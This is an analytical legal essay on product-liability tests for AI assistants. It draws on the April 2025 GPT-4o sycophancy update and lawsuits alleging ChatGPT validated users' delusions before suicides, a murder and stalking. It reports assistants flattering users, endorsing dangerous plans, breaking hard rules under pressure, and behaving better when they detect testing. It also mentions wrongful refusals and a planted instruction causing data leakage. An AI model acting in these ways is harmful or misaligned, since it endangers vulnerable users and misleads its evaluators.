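If a court treats an assistant as a product, the claimant has to prove that it was defective, not just that it caused harm. This is difficult with a behavioural flaw because every assistant gives some bad responses, and the parties are arguing about how many the law tolerates. American courts may compare the product with its maker's own plans, with the safety that ordinary users expect, or with a safer design that the maker could have sold. They developed these tests for physical objects such as bottles, buses and trucks.

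### Departing from the developer's specification

A claimant who alleges a manufacturing defect must show what the intended design was, but need not prove carelessness or propose a better design. For a truck, engineering drawings record the intended design. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is a behaviour specification, a document in which the developer describes how its model should respond. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude.

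Suppose a company writes in its model's specification that the model should not flatter users, but the model assures a man with a delusion that he has seen what everyone else missed. The claimant can argue that the company wrote down what it intended and delivered something else. Some courts have described manufacturing defects in terms that suit this argument. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California described a manufacturing defect as a difference from "the manufacturer's intended result". The Texas Supreme Court looks for a deviation from the product's "specifications or planned output".

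Developers can reply that a manufacturing defect distinguishes a bad unit from good ones. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines such a defect as a deviation affecting one product or batch, and because all copies of a model are identical, there is no sound copy for comparison. A claimant could treat each response as a separate unit, since responses to the same request vary. A harmful response would then look a little like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes, an example in *Barker*. But a developer supplies a model rather than individual responses, and the "planned output" in the Texas cases came from a factory.

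A specification also differs from a blueprint. A factory can measure each bolt and reject the short ones, but training only makes a model more likely to follow its specification, and the developer knows at release that it will sometimes fail. A model that complies nine times in ten may therefore be what the company planned to sell. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, used one language model to write test prompts and another to judge the responses. Anthropic's models followed their specification best, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged only 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution. If every departure were a manufacturing defect, every assistant on the market would be defective, and developers would have good reason to publish vague specifications or none.

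The reply is weaker when a developer presents a rule as absolute. *BMMS* (2026) measured how often models under pressure broke the rules that the Model Spec marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o broke them in 41.5 per cent of cases, though the version tested was sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec used. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, broke them in 31.7 per cent. The test applied pressure deliberately, so the figures don't show how often models break these rules in everyday use. But they make it harder for a company to argue that nobody should have taken its firmest rules literally.

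Claimants face a further obstacle in states that follow *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas case reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A nearly new pickup truck came apart at the rear axle. The driver blamed this for his crash, while Ford said the crash had caused it. A jury awarded him $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Besides showing that the truck had failed, the driver had to identify the specific deviation and rule out other causes. A saved transcript makes an assistant's deviation fairly easy to identify, but other causes are harder to rule out because the user's own settings or the deployer's system prompt may have produced the response.

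The argument from specifications looks weak as a manufacturing claim. A manufacturing claim would fit better if a company mistakenly released the wrong version of a model, or ran the right one with a safety filter switched off, because a correct version would then exist for comparison. Specifications are probably more useful as evidence under the other tests, where they can show that the developer recognised a danger and thought safer behaviour was achievable.

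### What ordinary users expect

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use (*Barker*). The claimant does not have to present an alternative design and often needs no expert witness. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test. California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, has kept it but narrowed it considerably.

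*Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) narrowed the consumer expectations test. In a collision, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and crushed the floor against her feet, breaking both her ankles. The Supreme Court of California held that ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave in such a crash. The test applies only when users can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be at a minimum, for example when a car explodes at a traffic light. Other claims require weighing the design's risks against its benefits.

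The California Court of Appeal applied this limit strictly in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). A woman left her key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with the door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in and put the car into gear, and it pinned her against a wall. She argued that Americans reasonably expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car. The judges said this might be true, but nearly every injury is unexpected, so every product would be defective if surprise were enough. They found no commonly accepted idea of how a car should guard against a toddler with access to the key, especially a car as unusual as this one. Harcourt had relied only on the consumer expectations test, so she lost the whole case, although the trial judge thought the car might be defective.

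*Harcourt* makes most claims about behavioural flaws harder to win. A user whose assistant forwarded private files after reading a planted instruction can say that nobody expects an email summary to end that way. But Harcourt also described her expectation by its result, and the court did not accept it. Claims about sycophancy are harder still, because it often develops over hundreds of messages and the user may enjoy it. The claims most likely to pass are those closest to the exploding car, such as one about an assistant that encourages a child who has announced a plan to die, because jurors don't need an expert to explain what is wrong with that.

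Claimants may gradually benefit as people become more familiar with AI assistants. California courts have applied the consumer expectations test to airbags, in one case because airbags had become commonplace, and many people now know assistants better than they knew airbags then. But people also learn from experience that chatbots make things up. If expectations were the only test, a flaw that everybody knew about could stop being a defect. The Supreme Court of California rejected that outcome in *Barker*, citing its earlier holding that a power mower with an obvious unguarded hole could still be defective. In California, a product that meets consumers' expectations can therefore still fail the test that follows.

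### Weighing risks against benefits

Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on steep ground when his co-workers saw the load start to tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and falling lumber struck him. His experts testified that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would have made the loader more dangerous, because an operator might need to get out quickly. Disputes over whether an assistant should have been safer involve the same kind of trade-off, because a model that refuses dangerous requests more often will also refuse some people who urgently need an answer.

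*Barker* listed five factors for a jury to weigh: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what harm it would do to the product and its users. American courts call this the risk-utility or risk-benefit test. Under the *Restatement*, the claimant must also prove that leaving out the reasonable alternative design made the product "not reasonably safe". The Texas Legislature has also put the burden of proof in design cases on the claimant.

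California puts most of that burden on the maker. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that feasibility and cost are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This is even truer of an assistant than of a loader. An outside engineer can inspect a loader, but only the developer has an assistant's training data, the internal test results and the versions it chose not to release. A California jury may also judge the design with hindsight, so a developer that took reasonable precautions can still lose.

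An example with invented numbers shows how the weighing works. Suppose an assistant endorses a dangerous plan in 20 of every million conversations, and one in 20 of these endorsements leads to a serious injury. That is one injury per million conversations. If each injury is valued at $500,000, a safer version that prevents 60 per cent of these endorsements would save $300,000 per million conversations.

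The safer version also wrongly refuses 5,000 more legitimate requests per million. If each refusal costs the user $20 in time and trouble, the total is $100,000. Building the safer version costs $20 million, spread over a billion conversations, which adds $20,000 per million. In symbols, the original design fails the test when

f × q × S × r > W × c + E

where f is the number of failures per million conversations, q the share that cause injury, S the loss per injury, r the share of failures that the safer version prevents, W the number of extra wrongful refusals, c the cost of each one and E the engineering cost. The left side is $300,000 and the right side is $120,000, so the original design is defective. Changing the inputs can reverse the answer:

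| Change from the starting figures | Harm avoided per million conversations | Cost per million conversations | Is the original design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| 20,000 extra wrongful refusals | $300,000 | $420,000 | No |
| 2 failures per million | $30,000 | $120,000 | No |
| 2 failures per million, $10 million per injury | $600,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Only 50 million conversations to share the engineering cost | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
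| Narrower fix: prevents 40% of failures, 500 extra refusals | $200,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

A design can be defective even if it rarely fails. In the fourth row the assistant fails in only 0.0002 per cent of conversations, yet the design is defective because each injury is so severe and the remedy costs little by comparison. Having many users does not excuse the failures either, because injuries and wrongful refusals rise in the same proportion as use, while the engineering cost per conversation falls. A large developer therefore has less excuse than a small one for omitting an expensive fix.

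The last row shows why a claimant should choose the alternative carefully. A model that is more cautious about everything is easy to attack as useless. A model that becomes more cautious only when a conversation shows signs of crisis prevents fewer injuries but loses very little usefulness.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the true figures. With the starting inputs, the two designs break even at 14,000 extra wrongful refusals per million. If the evidence leaves the jury unable to decide whether the true number is above or below that, the developer loses in California and the claimant loses in Texas.

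Courts do not require this arithmetic, and jurors may distrust a company that produces it. It also implies that a slight inconvenience to thousands of people can outweigh one person's death, which many people would reject on principle. It is useful for showing which facts the parties need to prove.

Claimants can look for an alternative design in a competitor's product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) does this with driverless cars, contrasting rival companies' rule of stopping safely with the manoeuvre a Cruise car made after a collision. *BMMS* offers a similar comparison for assistants. Two Claude models broke the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec in 22.0 and 23.2 per cent of cases, less often than OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. OpenAI could answer as General Motors did in *Soule*, when the claimant pointed to the Ford Mustang's frame. GM's witnesses said that the Mustang's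 frame did not suit the Camaro's overall design and was not clearly safer in every kind of crash. Similarly, a rival model may refuse more often or do worse at other tasks, and better compliance with a specification in tests does not by itself show that a model causes fewer injuries.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually good test of these ideas because OpenAI publicly explained how the flaw arose and had a less flattering version available. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says users reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

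The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the effect because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the mistake to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

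Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the results suggested that users liked it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

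The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A claimant injured during those few days would have a strong argument that the previous version was a reasonable alternative design. It was neither speculative nor too expensive, since OpenAI had run it for the same users the week before and restored it within about a day. American courts restrict using a later fix as evidence of a defect, but the previous version existed before any injury. The Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, would help show that OpenAI itself considered the new behaviour undesirable.

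OpenAI could point out that the update brought improvements the old version lacked, and that users in the A/B test liked it. Their approval is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds, because enjoying flattery is part of the problem. The claimant could also propose an intermediate design, with the memory and data improvements but without the new reward signal. OpenAI's better answer is that the restored version was only "more balanced", and nobody has shown that it was free of sycophancy. The claimant would need evidence that the old version would have responded differently to the same messages.

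The argument also applies only to a very short period. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, before the update, and his parents are suing over a version of GPT-4o that was already in use, so they cannot use the pre-update version as their safer alternative. Most other claimants will also need a different comparison, perhaps with an older model, a competitor's model or a version that OpenAI tested and never released.

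The other tests add little for a person injured that weekend. A manufacturing defect would be hard to show, even though OpenAI wrote that the model had acted "in ways that were not intended", because everyone received the same update and the training had rewarded the resulting behaviour. Users' complaints suggest that ordinary people have some idea of how much agreement is too much, but a Californian judge might find that idea too vague to set a minimum standard of safety.

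### The European test

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps the single European test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and adds any safety that EU or national law requires. According to the preamble, the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person expected. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but a judge decides what people are *entitled* to expect, so a claim need not fail merely because the product is too complicated for ordinary users to know what to expect.

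The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and characteristics, any applicable safety requirements, and the specific needs of its intended users. A companion app for teenagers would therefore face a higher standard than a tool for programmers.

Whether a product is defective also depends on its foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A lonely teenager who treats a homework assistant as a confidant is well within that description. A user who spends an hour trying to get past the safeguards may not be, but a developer that knows distressed users often claim to be writing fiction would struggle to argue that this tactic was unforeseeable.

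Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. Many assistants store memories of users and adapt to them, which seems to fit this description, although a developer might object that a typical assistant's weights do not change while it talks to a user. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This deprives developers of the argument that nobody chose the response or could have predicted it.

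Courts normally judge a product's safety as of its release date, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, they judge it as of the date that control ends. This also disadvantages developers, because a developer that runs an assistant on its own servers and can update it at any time keeps control throughout. A model released in January would then probably have to meet the safety expectations of the following November if people are still using it.

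The preamble says that a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of an AI model are more alike than two pacemakers from the same series, so one successful claim could make later ones much easier. Defendants will answer that a flaw in one kind of conversation is no evidence of a flaw in another, and a later claimant would probably have to show that the same tendency was involved in their case.

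Article 7 does not mention a reasonable alternative design, and it is unclear how much weight a court would give the costs in the worked example. English judges have disagreed about this under the 1985 directive's similar wording. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when the infection could not be avoided. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that avoidability was irrelevant. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a hip implant that fractured, another judge thought that avoidability and the balance of risks and benefits could be relevant. The argument that no one can eliminate hallucination or prompt injection would fail under the first approach but might help a developer under the second.

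### Does a general-purpose assistant have a safe design?

Developers' broadest objection is that a product for everyone cannot have one safe design. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A blunt reply may help a person with a grandiose business plan and hurt someone who is grieving. Testing also cannot certify a model's behaviour on every possible prompt. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) calculates that a maximum-length prompt for the now-retired GPT-4 could take about 10 to the power of 640,000 forms.

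The objection does not justify exempting developers from liability. Cars are also used by all sorts of people in countless situations, and moving a fuel tank to make one kind of crash safer can make another worse. *Barker* discusses this problem and treats it as a reason to weigh the alternatives, without suggesting that car makers should be exempt. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, most courts examine products like AI assistants feature by feature, so a claimant needs to identify only one feasible change that would have reduced the danger without doing comparable harm elsewhere.

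OpenAI's remark was also about preferences, and people can differ greatly over tone while agreeing that an assistant should not endorse a delusion. Its proposed remedies included a choice of default personalities and more control for users. If a design can vary with the user, it can presumably also vary with the risk, for example by responding differently to minors or after signs of a crisis. The developer would have to detect those conditions and would sometimes get them wrong, and checking users' ages reduces their privacy. A jury can count these among the design's drawbacks.

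The objection is strongest when a claimant tests the alternative version only on the conversation that caused the injury, because almost any failure looks preventable when a lawyer can design a model around one transcript. The experiments on drug questions and suggested answers showed that a repair can also make a model reject sensible requests and good advice. A persuasive claim would therefore test the alternative version on a broad sample of ordinary conversations. Few claimants can do that without access to the developer's models, so who bears the burden of proof matters at least as much as which test is used.

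## How can a claimant prove foreseeability and causation?

Every claim requires proof that the assistant's defect or the company's carelessness caused the injury. A negligence claim also requires proof that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a claim for failure to warn requires proof that it knew or should have known of the risk. Causation is especially hard to prove when the flaw is behavioural, because the model's answers vary and the harm usually depends on what a person then decided to do.

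### How much must the company have foreseen?

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge sanctioned lawyers whose brief cited six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Anyone who had tested the model could have predicted that it would invent some cases, even though nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that particular name. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that such fabrication is a foreseeable consequence of the technology's design. They support this with a calculation in which a model switches from sound legal text to invention at a predictable step. The calculation relies on a drastically simplified model and hand-picked numbers, so it illustrates the argument more than it proves it. A claimant hardly needs it to show foreseeability, because developers already publish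 how often their models make things up.

A court could ask whether the company should have foreseen the particular reply, the kind of injury, or only the class of behaviour. Every claim would fail if the claimant had to show that the company should have foreseen the particular reply, but almost every claimant would be helped if the class of behaviour were enough, because developers know that their models flatter users and state falsehoods.

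Courts have mostly required that the kind of injury be foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, welders' sparks set it alight, and a wharf burned. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire because they could not have foreseen that the oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

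American courts use similar reasoning, though in California the judge and jury each consider foreseeability. The judge considers the general category of conduct and harm when deciding whether a duty exists, and the jury considers the details of the case when deciding breach and causation. A developer may therefore lose an argument about foreseeability early in a case and win a similar one at trial.

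Foreseeability depends largely on how broadly the court describes the injury, and narrower descriptions favour the company. If an assistant confirms a user's delusions, the court might ask whether the company could have foreseen "injury during a mental health crisis", suicide, or the killing of a relative.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Federal judge Richard Seeborg touched on this problem in the litigation over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed Adams, who was 83, and then himself at their Connecticut home on 5 August 2025. Their estates allege that, over hundreds of hours of conversation, GPT-4o confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Adams's estate is suing in a California state court and Soelberg's in a federal court. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause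 the federal case because it overlapped with the state one.

Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, and that the risk of Soelberg's violence towards himself "may not be the same risk" as that of his violence towards his mother. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him making the same distinction about causation, because GPT-4o might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused one death but not the other.

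Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling decided only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. The ruling still helps defendants, because a company that had studied suicide among its users could argue that it had no reason to expect a homicide. Adams's estate can answer that there was a single risk, that the model would strengthen a paranoid belief about identifiable people. That seems persuasive on the facts alleged, because someone who believes his mother is trying to kill him is an obvious danger to her.

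### Knowing about one user

The Florida State University suits concern what OpenAI should have known about one person. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed in the shooting, alleges that OpenAI "should have realized" from the combination of the accused gunman's messages that mass casualties would follow, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). In one of the suits, OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's summary of the motion, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

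Joshi's argument depends on considering the messages together, because a question about guns or about busy times on a campus is usually innocent by itself. ChatGPT processed all the messages, but the law normally attributes knowledge to a company through its employees, and a model's processing of text may not be equivalent to an employee's knowledge. Joshi may have to show that a reasonable company would have had a system that detected the pattern and referred it to a person. Her case would be stronger if such a system had flagged the account, as the Raines allege happened in their case.

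Another claimant, a bystander injured by the shots, instead links the shooting to a behavioural flaw that OpenAI had publicly admitted. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) attributes the planning of the attack to ChatGPT's "sycophantic assistance". But OpenAI says it supplied only accurate answers to factual questions, and such answers are not flattery.

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, contains much more specific allegations about what OpenAI knew. The claimant alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports that identified her by name, and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company allegedly rejected his appeal that day but restored the account the next, saying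 it had made a mistake. She says he then emailed its safety team a link to one of the reports about her.

On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified the man by name and email address, called him her stalker, and said ChatGPT was validating his delusions and making him "more extreme and unpredictable". OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. Threats followed in late December, and police arrested him in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her account of the November emails, and no reported ruling has resolved the conflict.

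If Doe's account is right, OpenAI knew who the user and the victim were and how he was harassing her. It could argue that she reported harassment and not death threats, but her notice already described severe distress, the main injury she claims. The notice cannot show what OpenAI knew during the previous seven months of harassment, although the August events might. It also doesn't prove that closing the account would have stopped him, because he made several threats by voicemail and text message, which required no assistant, and he could have opened another account.

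In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated telling the police but decided against it. She opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 7 December 2026 the company asked federal courts to dismiss the resulting suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It denied that it had a psychotherapist's duty to warn potential victims, and said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but the claimants can ask why 1,800 refusals did not alert the company to a dangerous user.

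### What a company's own measurements prove

Companies also learn about risks by measuring them. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". That was 560,000 of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users at the time, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated.

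After publishing that estimate, OpenAI could hardly say that it did not expect users with delusions. But the post appeared on 27 October 2025, which was 17 days before Doe's message but six months after the Florida shooting and nearly three months after the Soelberg deaths. Claimants in the earlier cases will therefore want to know when staff began measuring and what the first results were. They can also use earlier statements. Doe's complaint, for example, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in August 2025 that GPT-4o "fell short" in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

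OpenAI's post gave estimates for three categories: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of them measures danger to other people, so if a court follows Seeborg's distinction, the post is better evidence of knowledge in a suicide case than in a homicide case.

The estimate counts users who showed possible signs of illness, and many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis. To suggest a causal effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or follow users over time. The estimate also does not show how often ChatGPT responded badly to these users, or how many came to harm.

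The count itself is also uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. To use invented numbers, suppose that 300 of a million users are in crisis and the system detects 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags 430 of the others, fewer than one in 2,000, it will report 700 people, or 0.07 per cent, most of whom are not in crisis. The true count could also be higher than the estimate, because detection systems miss people.

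Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence because the legal standard is what the company *should* have known. But a claimant would find it much harder to prove what tests would have shown than to quote results the company has published, so a company might still conclude that it is safer not to test.

### Replaying the conversation

Proving factual causation means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the company had met its legal duty. The parties can run the conversation many times on the version the user had and on a safer version, and compare how often each gives a harmful reply. A single rerun of a language model proves little, because the result might be chance.

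Suppose an expert replays a conversation 1,000 times on each version, up to the point where the user described a dangerous plan. The old version endorses the plan in 300 runs and the safer version in 120. The excess share is the part of the old version's harmful replies that the safer version would have avoided:

(30% − 12%) / 30% = 60%

This figure is a minimum because it assumes that the safer version would have failed only on occasions when the old one failed too. If the two versions' replies are independent random draws, the safer version would have had an 88 per cent chance (100 − 12) of giving a harmless reply. Both figures exceed the 50 per cent threshold that a civil claimant must pass. American courts have used similar reasoning about drugs. In the *Daubert* litigation over Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, the Ninth Circuit in 1995 required evidence that the drug had more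 than doubled the risk of birth defects, which corresponds to an excess share above 50 per cent.

However, the replay compares replies, and the claimant has to prove the cause of an injury. Suppose a person in this user's condition has a 4 per cent chance of injuring himself after a harmful reply and a 1 per cent chance after a harmless one. The reply then accounts for three-quarters of the injuries that follow harmful replies. To find the chance that the safer version would have prevented this injury, one multiplies that share by the 60 or 88 per cent from the replay, assuming that the two are independent:

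| Chance of injury after a harmful reply | Chance of injury after a harmless reply | Share of injuries due to the harmful reply | Chance that the safer version would have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 25% | 15% to 22% |
| 4% | 1% | 75% | 45% to 66% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 53% to 77% |

In the middle row, the safer version would probably have given a better reply, and the harmful reply probably caused the injury. Yet the probability of the claim as a whole may be below 50 per cent, depending on a technical assumption about randomness. In the first row, the replay evidence is just as good, but the claim clearly fails because the person was already in nearly as much danger.

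A replay cannot fill in the first two columns because it cannot reproduce the person's response. That evidence has to come from psychiatrists, relatives, studies of similar patients and the sequence of events. If a user acted within minutes of a reply and repeated its words, a jury may reasonably infer a connection, even though statistics could not establish one. Many claimants, including Doe and Joshi, allege that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the harm, the phrase used in California jury instructions. The phrase allows for several contributing causes, but conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

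The replay is open to challenge. Someone has to decide which replies are harmful, and clinicians disagree. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies for OpenAI in serious mental health situations found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. But across the mental health categories they assessed, the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The conversations were also chosen to be difficult, so the improvement may not apply to an ordinary user's history. Using too few runs also makes the result less certain. For a rate of 30 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 runs but about 20 points with 20 runs.

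A long conversation creates a more basic problem. If the expert replays only the last message, the safer version receives months of the old version's agreement as context, which may make it more agreeable. If the expert starts from the beginning, the user's later messages no longer fit, because he was answering replies that the safer version would not have given. An expert could use another model to play the user, but the other side would attack that as fiction. A reconstructed conversation may also get better behaviour than the original did, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report*. Replaying an exact copy of the original input largely avoids this problem, which is one reason complete logs are valuable.

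### When a person's choice comes in between

Even if the assistant's reply was a factual cause of the harm, a court may treat a later human decision as the legal cause. Older American cases often treated suicide as a voluntary act that ended the liability of anyone who had only been careless. Courts recognised exceptions, for example where the defendant's conduct had caused a mental illness that deprived the person who died of control, or where a hospital or jail had custody of that person.

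One California precedent favours developers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide or to refer people to professionals. An assistant is not a therapist either. But the Nallys' negligence claim concerned a failure to prevent a death, while the families suing OpenAI also allege active encouragement. A company that had only failed to notice a user's distress would be much closer to the pastors' position.

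California courts have also distinguished encouragement from mere expression. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station was liable because its contest had created the danger that young listeners would drive recklessly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to songs that Ozzy Osbourne had recorded years earlier for a general audience. His parents lost, partly because the court thought his death unforeseeable.

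An assistant that replies to a user's stated plan is more like the radio station than the record, because it responds to one person at the time of the decision. It also has information that neither the station nor Osbourne had. The same reasoning applies to crimes by users. A criminal act normally breaks the chain of causation, but not if the danger of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Doe therefore has an advantage over the Florida claimants, because she had told OpenAI about the man who threatened her.

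English law is relatively favourable to claimants where the defendant caused the mental illness. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine injured him, and killed himself almost six years after the accident. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because it was responsible for the depression that had impaired his judgement. A family suing over a chatbot would first have to prove that it caused or worsened the illness, which is usually the disputed point.

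### Logs, withdrawn models and trade secrets

The company holds most of the evidence for these arguments. A user can usually save a transcript, but it does not record the system prompt, the stored memories the software added, or the exact model version. A victim who was not the user may not even have the transcript. Doe pieced her complaint together from reports and emails that her former boyfriend had sent. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the former boyfriend's chat logs within four days.

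In the Tumbler Ridge litigation the claimants already had the logs, and OpenAI tried to keep the logs out of the public record. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal on 3 December 2026, though she allowed narrow redactions, including instructions for making weapons. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she called ChatGPT's responses to the user "a central issue". She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of users' communications, applies to ChatGPT. That finding could also affect what private litigants can obtain, because companies often rely on the Act when they refuse to give them the contents of someone else's account. Companies may also want the full logs in evidence. OpenAI, for example, says that the Tumbler Ridge claimants quote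 selectively.

The model can be harder to preserve than the conversation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Doe's complaint. An expert can run the replay test only if the company has kept the weights and settings of the version that was running on the relevant day and lets the expert use them. American litigants must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise a company that doesn't. That duty may not cover a model whose flaw comes to light years after its withdrawal.

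Developers will often object that training data, system prompts and internal test results are trade secrets. American judges usually respond by ordering disclosure to the claimant's lawyers and experts, who must keep the material confidential. However, the claimant must often survive a motion to dismiss before getting the material, and must then pay experts to examine it. In much of continental Europe, claimants have traditionally had far weaker rights to demand the other side's documents.

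### The EU's disclosure duties and presumptions

The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses this imbalance in Articles 9 and 10. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, but secrecy does not automatically excuse a party from disclosure. The court may also require a company to present complex evidence in an understandable form.

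The directive's preamble says that relevant evidence includes new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A table of past test results would seem to qualify. The directive does not clearly say whether a court can order a new experiment, such as a replay on an archived model.

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then requires courts to presume the defect in any of three situations:

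- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
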